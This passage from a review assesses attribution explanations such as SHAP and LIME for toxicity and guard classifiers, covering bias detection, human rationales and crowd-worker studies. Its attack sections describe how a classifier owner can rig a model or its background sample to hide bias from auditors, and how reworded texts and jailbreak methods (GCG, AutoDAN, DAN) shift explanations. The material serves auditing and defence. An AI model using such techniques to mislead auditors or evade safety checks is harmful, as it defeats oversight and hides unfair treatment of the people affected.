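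The researchers measured bias in a single prediction by swapping the group named in the text. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about "my Muslim neighbours" a toxicity score of 0.62, but the score is 0.35 with "Christian" and 0.31 with "Jewish". The two alternatives average 0.33, so the prediction has an unfairness of 0.29. The researchers then checked whether predictions with high unfairness also had large attributions on the group word.

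Wang and colleagues found that the best attribution methods helped identify biased predictions. These methods were occlusion, which removes one word and records the change in score, and several gradient methods that measure how strongly the model reacts to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers the score. They don't name Kernel SHAP among the best. In one test, they split 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a language model, in half by the size of the gradient at the group word. Unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. When they asked a much larger language model to pick out the biased predictions, its picks averaged 4.42 points and the rest averaged 2.35.

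Attributions were much less useful for choosing between classifiers. The researchers ranked several versions of each model by the average credit the group words received, and compared this ranking with the versions' unfairness on new comments. No attribution method did as well as measuring unfairness directly on a sample. Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, so values from two versions aren't comparable. If an operator replaces a classifier and the new one puts less credit on "Muslim", that doesn't show the new one is fairer.

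They also found that the methods that revealed bias best were not simply the most faithful ones. This may be because faithfulness tests usually concern the top-ranked words, and a word naming a social group can have a real but small effect on the score of a comment full of insults.

For one disputed flag, I don't see what an attribution adds to swapping the group word and rescoring the comment. Both methods need a list of group words, and the swap needs only one or two extra scores. The swap also gives the reviewer a result that is easy to understand, such as "with 'Christian' instead of 'Muslim', this comment would not have been flagged". Attributions could help where nobody knows which words to try, for example with a dialect or a local nickname, but the experiment didn't test this because it started from a known list.

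### How far people agree on the words

Plausibility tests compare attributions with the words that people highlight, but people often highlight different words. Muscato and colleagues report the agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For HateXplain, alpha is 0.49 for the highlighted words and 0.42 for the labels. Two experts who annotated the Portuguese comments agreed more, with an alpha of 0.62 for the words and 0.75 for the labels.

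One HateXplain post attacks people who support "illegal immigration" and "islamic culture refugees", and calls them idiots. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic", along with some of the political terms. The third labelled it merely offensive, did not mark "illegal", and was the only one to mark "idiot". These differences aren't careless mistakes, because the words an annotator marks depend on whether they read the post as an attack on migrants or as an insult to political opponents.

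A highlight can't match all three annotators, so researchers have to combine the annotators' markings first. Qureshi and colleagues count every word that any annotator marked, though a majority vote is more common. In this post, "idiot" would be part of the human reason under the first rule but not the second.

The measures of overlap can disagree as well. One common measure applies a cutoff to the attributions and counts a post as a success if the marked words overlap enough with those marked by people. Another, AUPRC, uses no cutoff and is higher when the method ranks the words people marked above the rest. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of one HateXplain classifier. The first scored 0.14 on the cutoff measure and 0.75 on AUPRC, while the second scored 0.50 and 0.44. The first version ranked the right words near the top, but the cutoff seems to have marked too many or too few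 words. Reviewers see a highlight after somebody has chosen a cutoff or a colour scale, so the cutoff measure is closer to their situation.

The most plausible attribution method also isn't always the most faithful. On the English posts in Qureshi and colleagues' comparison, attention weights matched people's highlights best, but removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the classifier's confidence most. On the Hinglish posts, LIME matched people best when the number of words was fixed, but its words had no more effect on the classifier than those chosen by Integrated Gradients. A developer who chooses the method with the most convincing highlights may well get a less faithful one.

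### Highlights trained together with the classifier

Islam and Surdeanu built a guard model, LEG, that produces its own highlights. A shared encoder turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its context. One small classifier uses these numbers to label the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and a second uses them to label each word. Training adjusts all three parts together. The largest version takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt, including the highlights, whereas SHAP runs a classifier many times.

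The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to label the training prompts word by word. They asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one question always contained a false assumption. If the model rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one, they kept the words it had listed in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", this left "hack" and "steal personal data", because the model had listed "account" in only one answer. This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86 percent in a third. They trained LEG on the remaining prompts without word labels.

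For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with the same encoder and explained it with LIME and SHAP. They added up SHAP's token values for each word and marked every word above a cutoff chosen to give the best results on separate data. They also trained a model that only labels words, independently of any prompt classifier. The table gives word-level F1 in percent for the large version of each model, trained and tested on the same dataset. F1 combines the share of marked words that are in the reference with the share of reference words that the method marked.

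| Source of the highlights | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Separate word labeller | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

SHAP is far behind, but this table scores each method against GPT-4o-mini's labels. LEG and the separate labeller were trained on such labels, while SHAP used them only to choose its cutoff. The test therefore mostly measures how well each method predicts what GPT-4o-mini would mark.

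The low scores therefore don't show that SHAP is unfaithful. If a classifier relies on the words "how do I", a faithful highlight should mark them, but it would lose points here because GPT-4o-mini would not mark them. A method can also score well without being faithful. The separate labeller beats SHAP on all three datasets, but it can't be explaining the classifier's decision because it has never had access to the classifier.

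It is also uncertain how well the reference labels match human judgment. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset, and chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o-mini was between 0.44 and 0.55. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". Against the expert's labels, LEG's scores fell to 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4. Islam and Surdeanu don't report these scores for SHAP, so the gap between SHAP and LEG on human labels is unknown.

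Some violations are hard to locate in particular words. A request to reproduce a whole novel breaks the copyright rule because of what it asks for, and the novel's title is no more unsafe than any other word. On WildGuardMix, a smaller version of LEG had an F1 of 87.3 for detecting prompts with copyright violations, but only 47.7 for identifying the words responsible. Its word-level F1 for toxic language and hate speech was 78.5.

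To check LEG's faithfulness, the researchers masked the words that it had marked as unsafe with the most confidence, and measured how well it still recognised unsafe prompts:

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

They conclude that the highlights are faithful. The fall on AEGIS2.0 is large, and masking random words probably wouldn't have the same effect. But the test has no random-word control, so it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from masking any words at all. It also didn't include SHAP, so the study doesn't compare the two methods' faithfulness. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered the score by only about ten points, so for most of those prompts the verdict must have depended on more than those words.

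Another problem with treating the fall as proof is that any good classifier should become less sure when the dangerous words are masked. If someone masks "kill" in "how do I kill my neighbour", the remaining text is no longer clearly dangerous. The separate word labeller's highlights would therefore probably pass the same test. LEG's design also doesn't make the verdict depend on the marked words, because its two small classifiers read the same encoder's output side by side. Training them together makes them more likely to use similar information but doesn't guarantee it.

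LEG's highlights may still help a reviewer more than SHAP's in finding where a prompt might break the rules. But they are closer to a second opinion on the text than to an explanation of why the classifier flagged it, and an operator should label them that way.

### Differences between demographic groups

Average scores can hide posts on which highlights match human reasons unusually badly. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compares the match for HateXplain posts about eight groups, including women, refugees, Arabs and Jews. The study ranks words by SHAP and by Integrated Gradients and measures the match with AUPRC.

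SHAP's highlights for a BERT classifier matched people's less well overall than those from Integrated Gradients, scoring 0.43 against 0.52. SHAP scored 0.45 on posts about Arabs and 0.37 on posts about Jews. Scores for Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.58 on posts about women to 0.47 on posts about refugees. The paper gives this gap as 0.08, although the two figures differ by 0.11.

The differences between groups were statistically significant for Integrated Gradients but not for SHAP. The Integrated Gradients result is probably less certain than it looks, because the 27,566 cases come from about 20,000 posts, so some posts count more than once, and relatively few posts are about refugees.

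Talukdar and colleagues reduced the gaps with a different training method. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict people's highlights while making it harder to tell from the classifier's internal numbers which group a post was about. The gap for SHAP fell from 0.05 to 0.02, and the overall match rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Learning from human highlights contributed more to improving the match, while hiding the group contributed more to reducing the gap.

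The cause of the gaps is also unclear. The classifier may rely on odd words in posts about some groups, or annotators may disagree more about those posts. The measure itself could also contribute. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people marked, so even a useless method would score higher for a group whose posts have a larger share of marked words. Scoring random rankings on the same posts would show how much of each gap this explains.

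## Attacks that change the explanation

The tests so far used classifiers and texts that nobody had designed to mislead a reviewer reading the highlights. Three parties might want to mislead one. The classifier's owner may want to hide a bias, and controls how the classifier scores every input. Whoever computes the explanation may want a particular result, and chooses the baseline, the sampling and the software settings. The author of a flagged text may want the reviewer to look at the wrong words, but controls only the wording.

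### Classifiers built to pass inspection

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a classifier's owner can exploit this by making it discriminate on real inputs and follow a harmless rule on inputs that look altered. The owner needs full control of the classifier and a sample of real data. The auditor can only submit inputs and see the results.

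Suppose a toxicity classifier scores a post 0.80 if it contains "Muslim" and 0.10 otherwise. If the post contains a mask token, however, the classifier instead scores it 0.80 if it contains "noisy" and 0.10 otherwise. The flagged post is "my Muslim neighbour is noisy", and the players are "Muslim" and "noisy".

| Players present | Score with mask tokens in the gaps | Score with "Scottish" and "quiet" in the gaps |
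|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Muslim | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| noisy | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Muslim, noisy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Replacing words with mask tokens gives "noisy" a Shapley value of 0.70 and "Muslim" a value of zero. Using natural replacements instead swaps the two values. Both calculations are exact, but only the second shows how the classifier treats posts that people write.

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three tabular datasets, with classifiers that decided only by race or gender. In the table, "hidden" is the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked a harmless feature first instead of the sensitive one. The last column shows how often, on real cases, the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased one.

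| Data and sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 criminal defendants, race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities, race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants, gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Fooling SHAP changed the classifier's decisions on up to a quarter of real cases, a drawback for its owner, while fooling LIME changed none. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features instead of one. The attack then succeeded in only 67 percent of cases on COMPAS and 71 percent on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's efficiency axiom, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one explains the output.

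An auditor can still detect the bias in the classifier's decisions on real cases by comparing outcomes between groups, or by changing "Muslim" to "Scottish" in complete posts and rescoring them.

The result has held up so far. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical figures, but they mostly used the original team's code, so the test was not fully independent.

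There is less evidence for text. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which Junlin Wang and others made gradient-based explanations misleading by adding a second model to a language-processing model. This shows that a model's owner can manipulate some text explanations, but SHAP in its usual model-independent form does not use gradients. The attack on SHAP would probably be easy where the software inserts mask tokens, since users never write them. It would be harder where the software deletes words instead, because many real posts are also ungrammatical.

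### Natural replacements and combined scores

Slack and colleagues also varied how accurately the rigged classifier could tell altered inputs from real ones, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could not separate them, the attack failed and both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. LIME was very easy to fool once F1 passed 0.8. SHAP began to give misleading results at about 0.45, but hiding race completely in its explanations required very accurate detection.

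This is a reason to use natural replacements such as "Scottish", although the experiment did not test them as a defence. They take more work than a mask token, because someone must choose them or run a language model to generate them. An owner who knows how the auditor generates replacements could also train the classifier to detect that style of text. Pairs of real posts that differ in one word would be harder to detect, especially if the auditor keeps them secret until the test.

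Chauhan and colleagues propose a different defence, SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to poor detectors with SHAP's slower decline against good ones. On COMPAS, the combined score identified race in more than 80 percent of cases until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, after which that percentage declined gradually.

However, the rigged classifiers in this test were built to fool LIME or SHAP, and an attacker who knew about SHLIME would build one to fool it. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs such an attack. They also leave open whether SHLIME explains ordinary classifiers as well as SHAP does.

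Multiplying LIME and SHAP values can produce the wrong ranking even when SHAP's ranking is correct. In one COMPAS case from Slack and colleagues, the attack reduced LIME's value for race to 0 and raised its value for a harmless feature to 0.42. Suppose the attack did not affect SHAP, which gave race 0.40 and the harmless feature 0.02. The products would be 0 for race and 0.0084 for the harmless feature, so the harmless feature would rank first.

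Multiplying SHAP and LIME values can also give a word the wrong sign. In the Python prompt, "process" had a Shapley value of −0.125. If LIME gave it −0.20, the product would be +0.025, and the reviewer would see "process" marked as a word that raised the score. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication because they assumed SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can fall outside that range. SHLIME also requires running both methods, and its values no longer add up to the change in score. These problems make natural replacements the better defence for a reviewer.

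### Choosing a favourable comparison

Whoever computes the explanations can make them misleading without changing the classifier. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) consider a company whose classifier favours one group on average. The company claims that the gap comes from acceptable features. For a job that involves heavy lifting, for example, it might attribute the gap between men and women to muscle mass.

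To check the claim, an auditor computes SHAP values for the disadvantaged group. The other group provides the background sample, whose values stand in for missing features. The auditor can run the classifier on any input and knows its scores for everyone in the company's data. But the company treats the other features as private and gives the auditor only a small sample of complete cases from each group.

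The sensitive feature's attribution is approximately a weighted average over the background cases:

$$\Phi_s \approx \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_s(z_j)$$

Here $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the attribution when only case $z_j$ supplies the stand-ins, and $\omega_j$ is the chance of drawing that case. Honest sampling gives every case the same chance, but the company favours cases that make the total small while keeping the sample's scores close to those of the full dataset.

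Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200. The sensitive feature's attribution fell by about 90 percent in the median attack on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and by about 50 percent on income and crime data. The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the sample's scores with all the scores, and consistently failed to detect the fraud. The company can run the same tests before it hands over the sample, which makes them a weaker check. The auditor could also reproduce the misleading attributions from the sample with standard SHAP software, so reproducing a result does not show that the comparison was fair.

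The experiments used tabular data and averages over groups. The attack relies on how SHAP averages over its background data, so it also works on newer classifiers, but the size of the effect depends on the data. For text, the equivalent of choosing the background data is often choosing the replacement word. In an earlier invented example, a comment about "my Muslim neighbours" scored 0.62, compared with 0.35 for "Christian" and 0.31 for "Jewish". Suppose "Arab" gives 0.58. If the group word is the only feature being attributed, its attribution is 0.27 when replaced with "Christian", 0.31 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Arab". The average is 0.21, but a company that compared the comment only with the "Arab" version could report 0.04.

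Whoever produces an explanation can also manipulate it by drawing random samples repeatedly and keeping the result that suits them best. Laberge and colleagues found that this worked less well than their own attack, because averages over a whole group vary little between samples. Explanations of single texts can vary much more, as Yang and colleagues showed by running Kernel SHAP repeatedly, so someone who wanted to remove a particular word from a highlight might need only a few runs.

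The defence is to fix the background data, replacement rule, number of samples and random seed before anyone sees the results, and to publish them. The auditor or a public random procedure also has to choose the background sample, because publishing it would not stop the attack Laberge and colleagues describe, in which the auditor already had the company's sample. For tabular data, this means giving outsiders access to personal records. A text explainer that uses one fixed replacement needs no background sample, so publishing its settings raises few privacy concerns. But a fixed rule can still be poor, so the auditor should also be able to try others.

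Someone who controls only the reported scores can also mislead an auditor. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) describe an attack that swaps scores between people who are close together in the ranking but belong to different groups. The list of scores stays the same, but some scores are assigned to different people. The attacker must know each person's group, and could be a model's distributor or someone with access to the logging system.

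On 520 diabetes records, one setting changed the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions from 2.40 to 0.99, where 1 means equal rates. After the attacks, the SHAP value for gender was effectively zero. But the same setting worsened equal odds, another fairness measure, from 0.03 to −0.26, where 0 is ideal. On German Credit, the ratio began at 0.90 and ended between 0.82 and 0.94, with several settings making it worse. Neither dataset contained text. An auditor could detect the exchange by rescoring individual cases and comparing the results with the log.

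### Small changes in wording

Studies where the attacker wrote the content have used text from the start. Sinha and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms, chosen so that the classifier's output stayed the same but the explanation from LIME or Integrated Gradients changed. They tested this on 500 short film-review sentences, 500 news articles and up to 500 long film reviews. The attacker could see the classifier's output and the explanation for every version of a text.

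Sinha and colleagues measured the change by rank correlation, where 1 again means the same order. The table shows the averages for short film-review sentences when the attack changed less than 10 percent of the words, typically one or two. For comparison, they also picked replacements without considering how they would affect the explanation.

| Classifier | Integrated Gradients, attack | Integrated Gradients, random | LIME, attack | LIME, random |
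|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| BERT trained to resist attacks on its verdict | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

More than half of the change for DistilBERT and RoBERTa would have happened without an attacker, because any rewording affects the ranking. The attack lowered the correlation by a further 0.15 to 0.17. The half of the words ranked most important changed less. For DistilBERT with Integrated Gradients, 77 percent of that half stayed the same after the attack, compared with 81 percent after random replacements. The last row suggests that training a classifier to keep its verdict under attack does not make its explanations more stable. On news articles, this classifier's correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to 0.38.

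*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar attack on Integrated Gradients, gradient size and attention weights, using six types of classifier and five datasets of news, fake news, film reviews and Yelp reviews. The attack changed attributions more than random replacements did on every dataset, with every classifier and explanation method. No type of classifier clearly made the two gradient methods more stable, but attention weights were more stable in transformers such as BERT than in an older type of network.

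Most platform users see neither scores nor highlights, so attacks that don't require access to them are more relevant. Ivankay and colleagues altered texts to attack one classifier, then tested them on others. These texts changed the explanations more than random replacements did, in some cases by about 0.4 in correlation when a tenth of the words differed, but much less than attacks made directly on those classifiers. A fixed list of replacements, which requires no access to the target classifier, also had some effect.

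Neither study tested SHAP or abusive posts, and the classifiers they used are small and old by current standards. Both attacks tried to change the explanation as much as possible. An author who wants a reviewer to overlook a threat has to move the highlight away from particular words, which is harder, and neither study measured how often that works.

A changed explanation is not necessarily wrong, because a classifier may reach the same verdict on two similar texts for different reasons. Ivankay and colleagues argue instead that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick" lowered the classifier's confidence in a negative verdict from 0.98 to 0.57. The classifier responded differently to the new words, so a faithful explanation should have changed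 too. To show that the attack made the explanation less faithful, the researchers would have had to delete the newly highlighted words and measure the effect on the score.

Some replacements weren't synonyms either. In a news story from Ivankay and colleagues' tests, "Rumsfeld" became "Clinton", and a person would notice that the story now concerned a different politician. The classifier still put the story in the "world" category, with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.99, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the change fell to −0.07.

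Awkward wording can reveal an attack. Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. For DistilBERT, average perplexity rose from 131 to about 286 on short film-review sentences and from 39 to 65 on long reviews. But in moderation, slang and misspellings also raise perplexity, so a filter based on it would produce many false alarms.

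When a post is short, the reviewer's simplest protection against a manipulated highlight is to read the whole post. Manipulated highlights are more dangerous in a long conversation, where the reviewer may read only the highlighted passages.

### A guarantee for words that reverse the verdict

An author can also change a few words to reverse the verdict while the explanation gives those words little credit. The reviewer then has a wrong verdict and little indication of what caused it. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this attack. The guarantee doesn't cover the attacks by Sinha, Ivankay and their colleagues, which leave the verdict unchanged.

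EnsembleSHAP works only with classifiers that vote. The system keeps a random group of *k* words from a text of *d* words, masks the rest and asks an ordinary classifier for a verdict. It repeats this many times and normally takes the majority verdict. A word's credit depends on how often groups containing it vote for the final verdict:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(\text{the group votes for the final verdict} \mid \text{the group contains word } i\bigr)$$

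Suppose the text is "kill a Python process" and two words are kept at a time. The classifier flags every pair that contains "kill", and the system flags the text if more than a tenth of the pairs are flagged. Three of the six possible pairs contain "kill", so the vote share is 0.5. "Kill" gets ¼ × 1 = 0.25 because all three of its pairs are flagged. Each other word also appears in three pairs, but only one of them is flagged, so it gets ¼ × ⅓ ≈ 0.083. The four values add up to the vote share.

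The word "a" gets credit although it never affected a vote, because EnsembleSHAP does not satisfy the dummy axiom. Wang and Jia prove that the method still ranks words in the same order as the Shapley values for the voting system. A reviewer can therefore use the ranking, but a positive value is not evidence that a word mattered.

To reverse the verdict, an attacker must change enough votes, and an edited word can affect only the votes of groups that contain it. The edited words therefore receive more credit for the new verdict. Wang and Jia use this to derive a minimum number of edited words that must appear among the top-ranked words if the attacker changed no more than a set number. The guarantee is stronger when the original vote was clear and each group contains a small share of the text. It weakens as the attacker changes more words.

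The EnsembleSHAP paper also tested known attacks, including one in which a hidden trigger word, inserted three times into a film review, changed the verdict. EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89 percent of the inserted triggers, compared with 49 percent for Shapley values. But the comparison favours EnsembleSHAP, because the Shapley values were computed only for the single classifier inside the voting system. Computing them for the whole system would have taken far too many runs.

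The test closest to a guard model used jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get a language model to answer it. The voting system flagged a prompt as harmful if more than a tenth of its shortened versions counted as harmful. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked words belonged to the harmful request, for three ways of writing such prompts:

| Jailbreak method | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME |
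|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66.4% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| AutoDAN | 43.4% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| DAN | 37.8% | 13.7% | 33.2% |

EnsembleSHAP did best against each attack, but its lead was negligible for GCG. For the other two attacks, most of its top-ranked words lay outside the harmful request.

Collecting the votes takes most of the computation, with 1,000 classifier runs per text in the standard setting and 10,000 for the guarantee. After that, computing the attribution takes about 0.03 seconds and the guarantee less than half a second. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 85.5 percent for long film reviews and 91.0 percent for news. Ordinary BERT classifiers reached 89.4 and 94.2 percent on the same collections in Ivankay and colleagues' experiments, though with different training and test samples.

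An operator that screens millions of posts is unlikely to run a classifier 1,000 times on each one. It could use the voting system only for appeals, but the explanation would then describe the voting system's result rather than the original flag under appeal.

### Reviewers inside the company and auditors outside it

When reviewers work for the company that owns the classifier, the most likely attacker is the author of a flagged text, because the company usually gains nothing from deceiving its own reviewers. The company can also let reviewers delete or replace a highlighted word and see the new score, which shows them when the word had little effect on the verdict.

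This changes if the company rents the classifier. The vendor may want to hide a fault, and the company then has the same problem as an outside auditor. Whoever computes the explanation can also mislead reviewers unintentionally. A developer who tries several baselines and keeps the one with the most sensible highlights is choosing a favourable comparison, much like the company in Laberge and colleagues' scenario.

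The owner and the explaining party pose a greater threat to an outside auditor than individual authors do. An audit covers many posts, and most of their authors have no interest in the highlights. The auditor may be examining a different classifier from the one in use. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that SHAP and LIME cannot detect this because they use only a model's outputs. An owner who can identify the auditor's account can give it a different classifier without having to detect altered texts, so natural replacements don't protect against this.

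Popoola and Sheppard's suggestions include inspecting the model itself and using models that are interpretable by design. An auditor who can't inspect the model could submit matched posts through ordinary user accounts and compare the platform's decisions. If the platform removes a post about a Muslim neighbour but keeps the same post about a Scottish one, the auditor has evidence of unequal treatment that doesn't depend on the owner's explanation.

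## Experiments with crowd workers

Most experiments on whether highlights help people judge flags have used crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

### What an experiment has to compare

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs three groups of people judging texts. One sees only the text, the second also sees the classifier's verdict, and the third sees the text, the verdict and an explanation. Without the second group, researchers could mistake a benefit of the verdict for a benefit of the explanation.

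The classifier also has to be wrong on some of the texts. Suppose people follow its verdict 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 90 percent of the time with one, whether or not the verdict is right. With these invented figures, their accuracy on a yes-or-no question depends on how good the classifier is:

| Classifier's accuracy | People's accuracy without explanation | People's accuracy with explanation |
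|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% |

The explanation only makes people more likely to accept the classifier's verdicts, whether right or wrong. When the classifier is 80 percent accurate, this looks like a 12-point improvement in their decisions. But they also accept 90 percent of the wrong verdicts instead of 70 percent, which is a serious problem when their job is to catch the classifier's mistakes. A test for overreliance must therefore report results for right and wrong verdicts separately.

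A participant who agrees with an AI's wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without it. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, therefore asked participants for an answer both before and after they saw the AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals information in several stages to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation within the same decision.

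### Accuracy

The most direct test on toxic text is *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020). Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so participants had to predict other people's judgments. First, 108 workers rated 96 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, with 54 workers per comment. Another 480 workers then each read 48 of the comments and guessed what share of the raters had called each one toxic: under 25 percent, 25 to 50, 50 to 75, or over 75. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The workers earned five cents for each correct answer.

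The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the classifier got wrong. The classifier picks the right range 86 percent of the time on a random sample, but it was right on only 37.5 percent of the chosen comments, according to the new ratings. The instructions warned participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

Each of the six conditions had 80 participants. Full highlights marked everything the classifier treated as toxic, and partial highlights marked only the most toxic passage. Keyword highlights came from a second, much simpler classifier that gives each word a fixed weight regardless of context.

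| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Missed toxicity | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no verdict | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Verdict only | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Verdict and full highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
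| Verdict and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Verdict and keyword highlights | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

Accuracy was 0.524 among people who saw the verdict with highlights and 0.525 among those who saw it without them. People who saw only the comment scored 0.544, but none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

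The highlights came from an attention model, not from Shapley values. One part of the model selects words, and another part scores the comment after reading only those words. The highlights were therefore probably more faithful than SHAP's usually are, so it is unlikely that the result came from highlights missing what the classifier responded to. But the display was simpler than SHAP's can be. It only marked words in red, and did not show when a word had lowered the score, as "process" did in the Python prompt. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that a more informative display might have helped.

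Keyword highlights did about as well as the classifier's own highlights, even though they came from a different model and so could not explain its verdict. This suggests that participants used highlights to find suspicious words rather than to check the classifier's reasoning. But the evidence is weak, because the classifier rated about half of the comments as not toxic, and all three kinds of highlights left those comments mostly unmarked.

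In a master's thesis, Yao showed people SHAP values for text. Seventy volunteers, recruited through personal networks, student groups and online forums, judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake. The AI adviser was a RoBERTa classifier, and Yao chose the items so that it was wrong on ten. Colours showed whether a token had pushed the classifier towards "fake" or "true", with stronger shades for larger values. Each participant judged five items in each of five conditions. In two conditions, participants clicked to reveal the 24 strongest tokens three at a time. One of these two conditions also included a warning that the classifier may fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

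| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.4% | – | – | +2.2 |
| Verdict only | 70.6% | 91.4% | 60.7% | +5.1 |
| Verdict, all SHAP values at once | 70.0% | 91.0% | 61.4% | +8.1 |
| Verdict, SHAP values in steps | 73.1% | 94.3% | 58.6% | +10.3 |
| The same, with a warning | 71.7% | 87.6% | 52.1% | +4.6 |

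Showing all SHAP values at once did not improve on showing the verdict alone, even though this display had the shades and second colour that the Wikipedia experiment lacked. Participants did slightly better without AI than with it, which is unsurprising because the AI's advice was right on only 60 percent of the items.

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) set a task closer to a moderator's, because a classifier had flagged every text. Their 283 participants each reviewed 12 tweets flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. The researchers chose low-confidence flags, and only six of the 12 were correct. All participants knew that the tweets had been flagged. One group saw no explanation, another saw a saliency map in which LIME highlighted the most important words, and a third saw a counterfactual, a slightly altered tweet that the classifier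 would not have flagged. In one counterfactual, "chinese virus" became "corona virus".

The paper reports significantly higher accuracy with saliency maps than with counterfactuals. However, the published averages, 47.6 and 46.5 percent, are too close to produce the reported effect size, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both averages are below the 50 percent that someone would get by accepting every flag. The paper reports no significant gain in accuracy from either explanation over the flag alone. Since all the participants knew about the flags, the experiment can't show how people would have judged the tweets unaided.

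This is discouraging for the idea of showing reviewers how an edit would change the verdict. But the researchers wrote the edits, and participants could not try their own. Another problem with showing edits is that the classifier can be wrong about the edited text too. Removing the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from the end of one tweet cleared the flag, but the rest of the tweet still insulted Chinese people.

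Explanations seem to add little to accuracy across many kinds of task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. In the comparison between a verdict with an explanation and a verdict alone, which covered 7,706 participants, the average effect was 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The standard deviation of participants' accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment was about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

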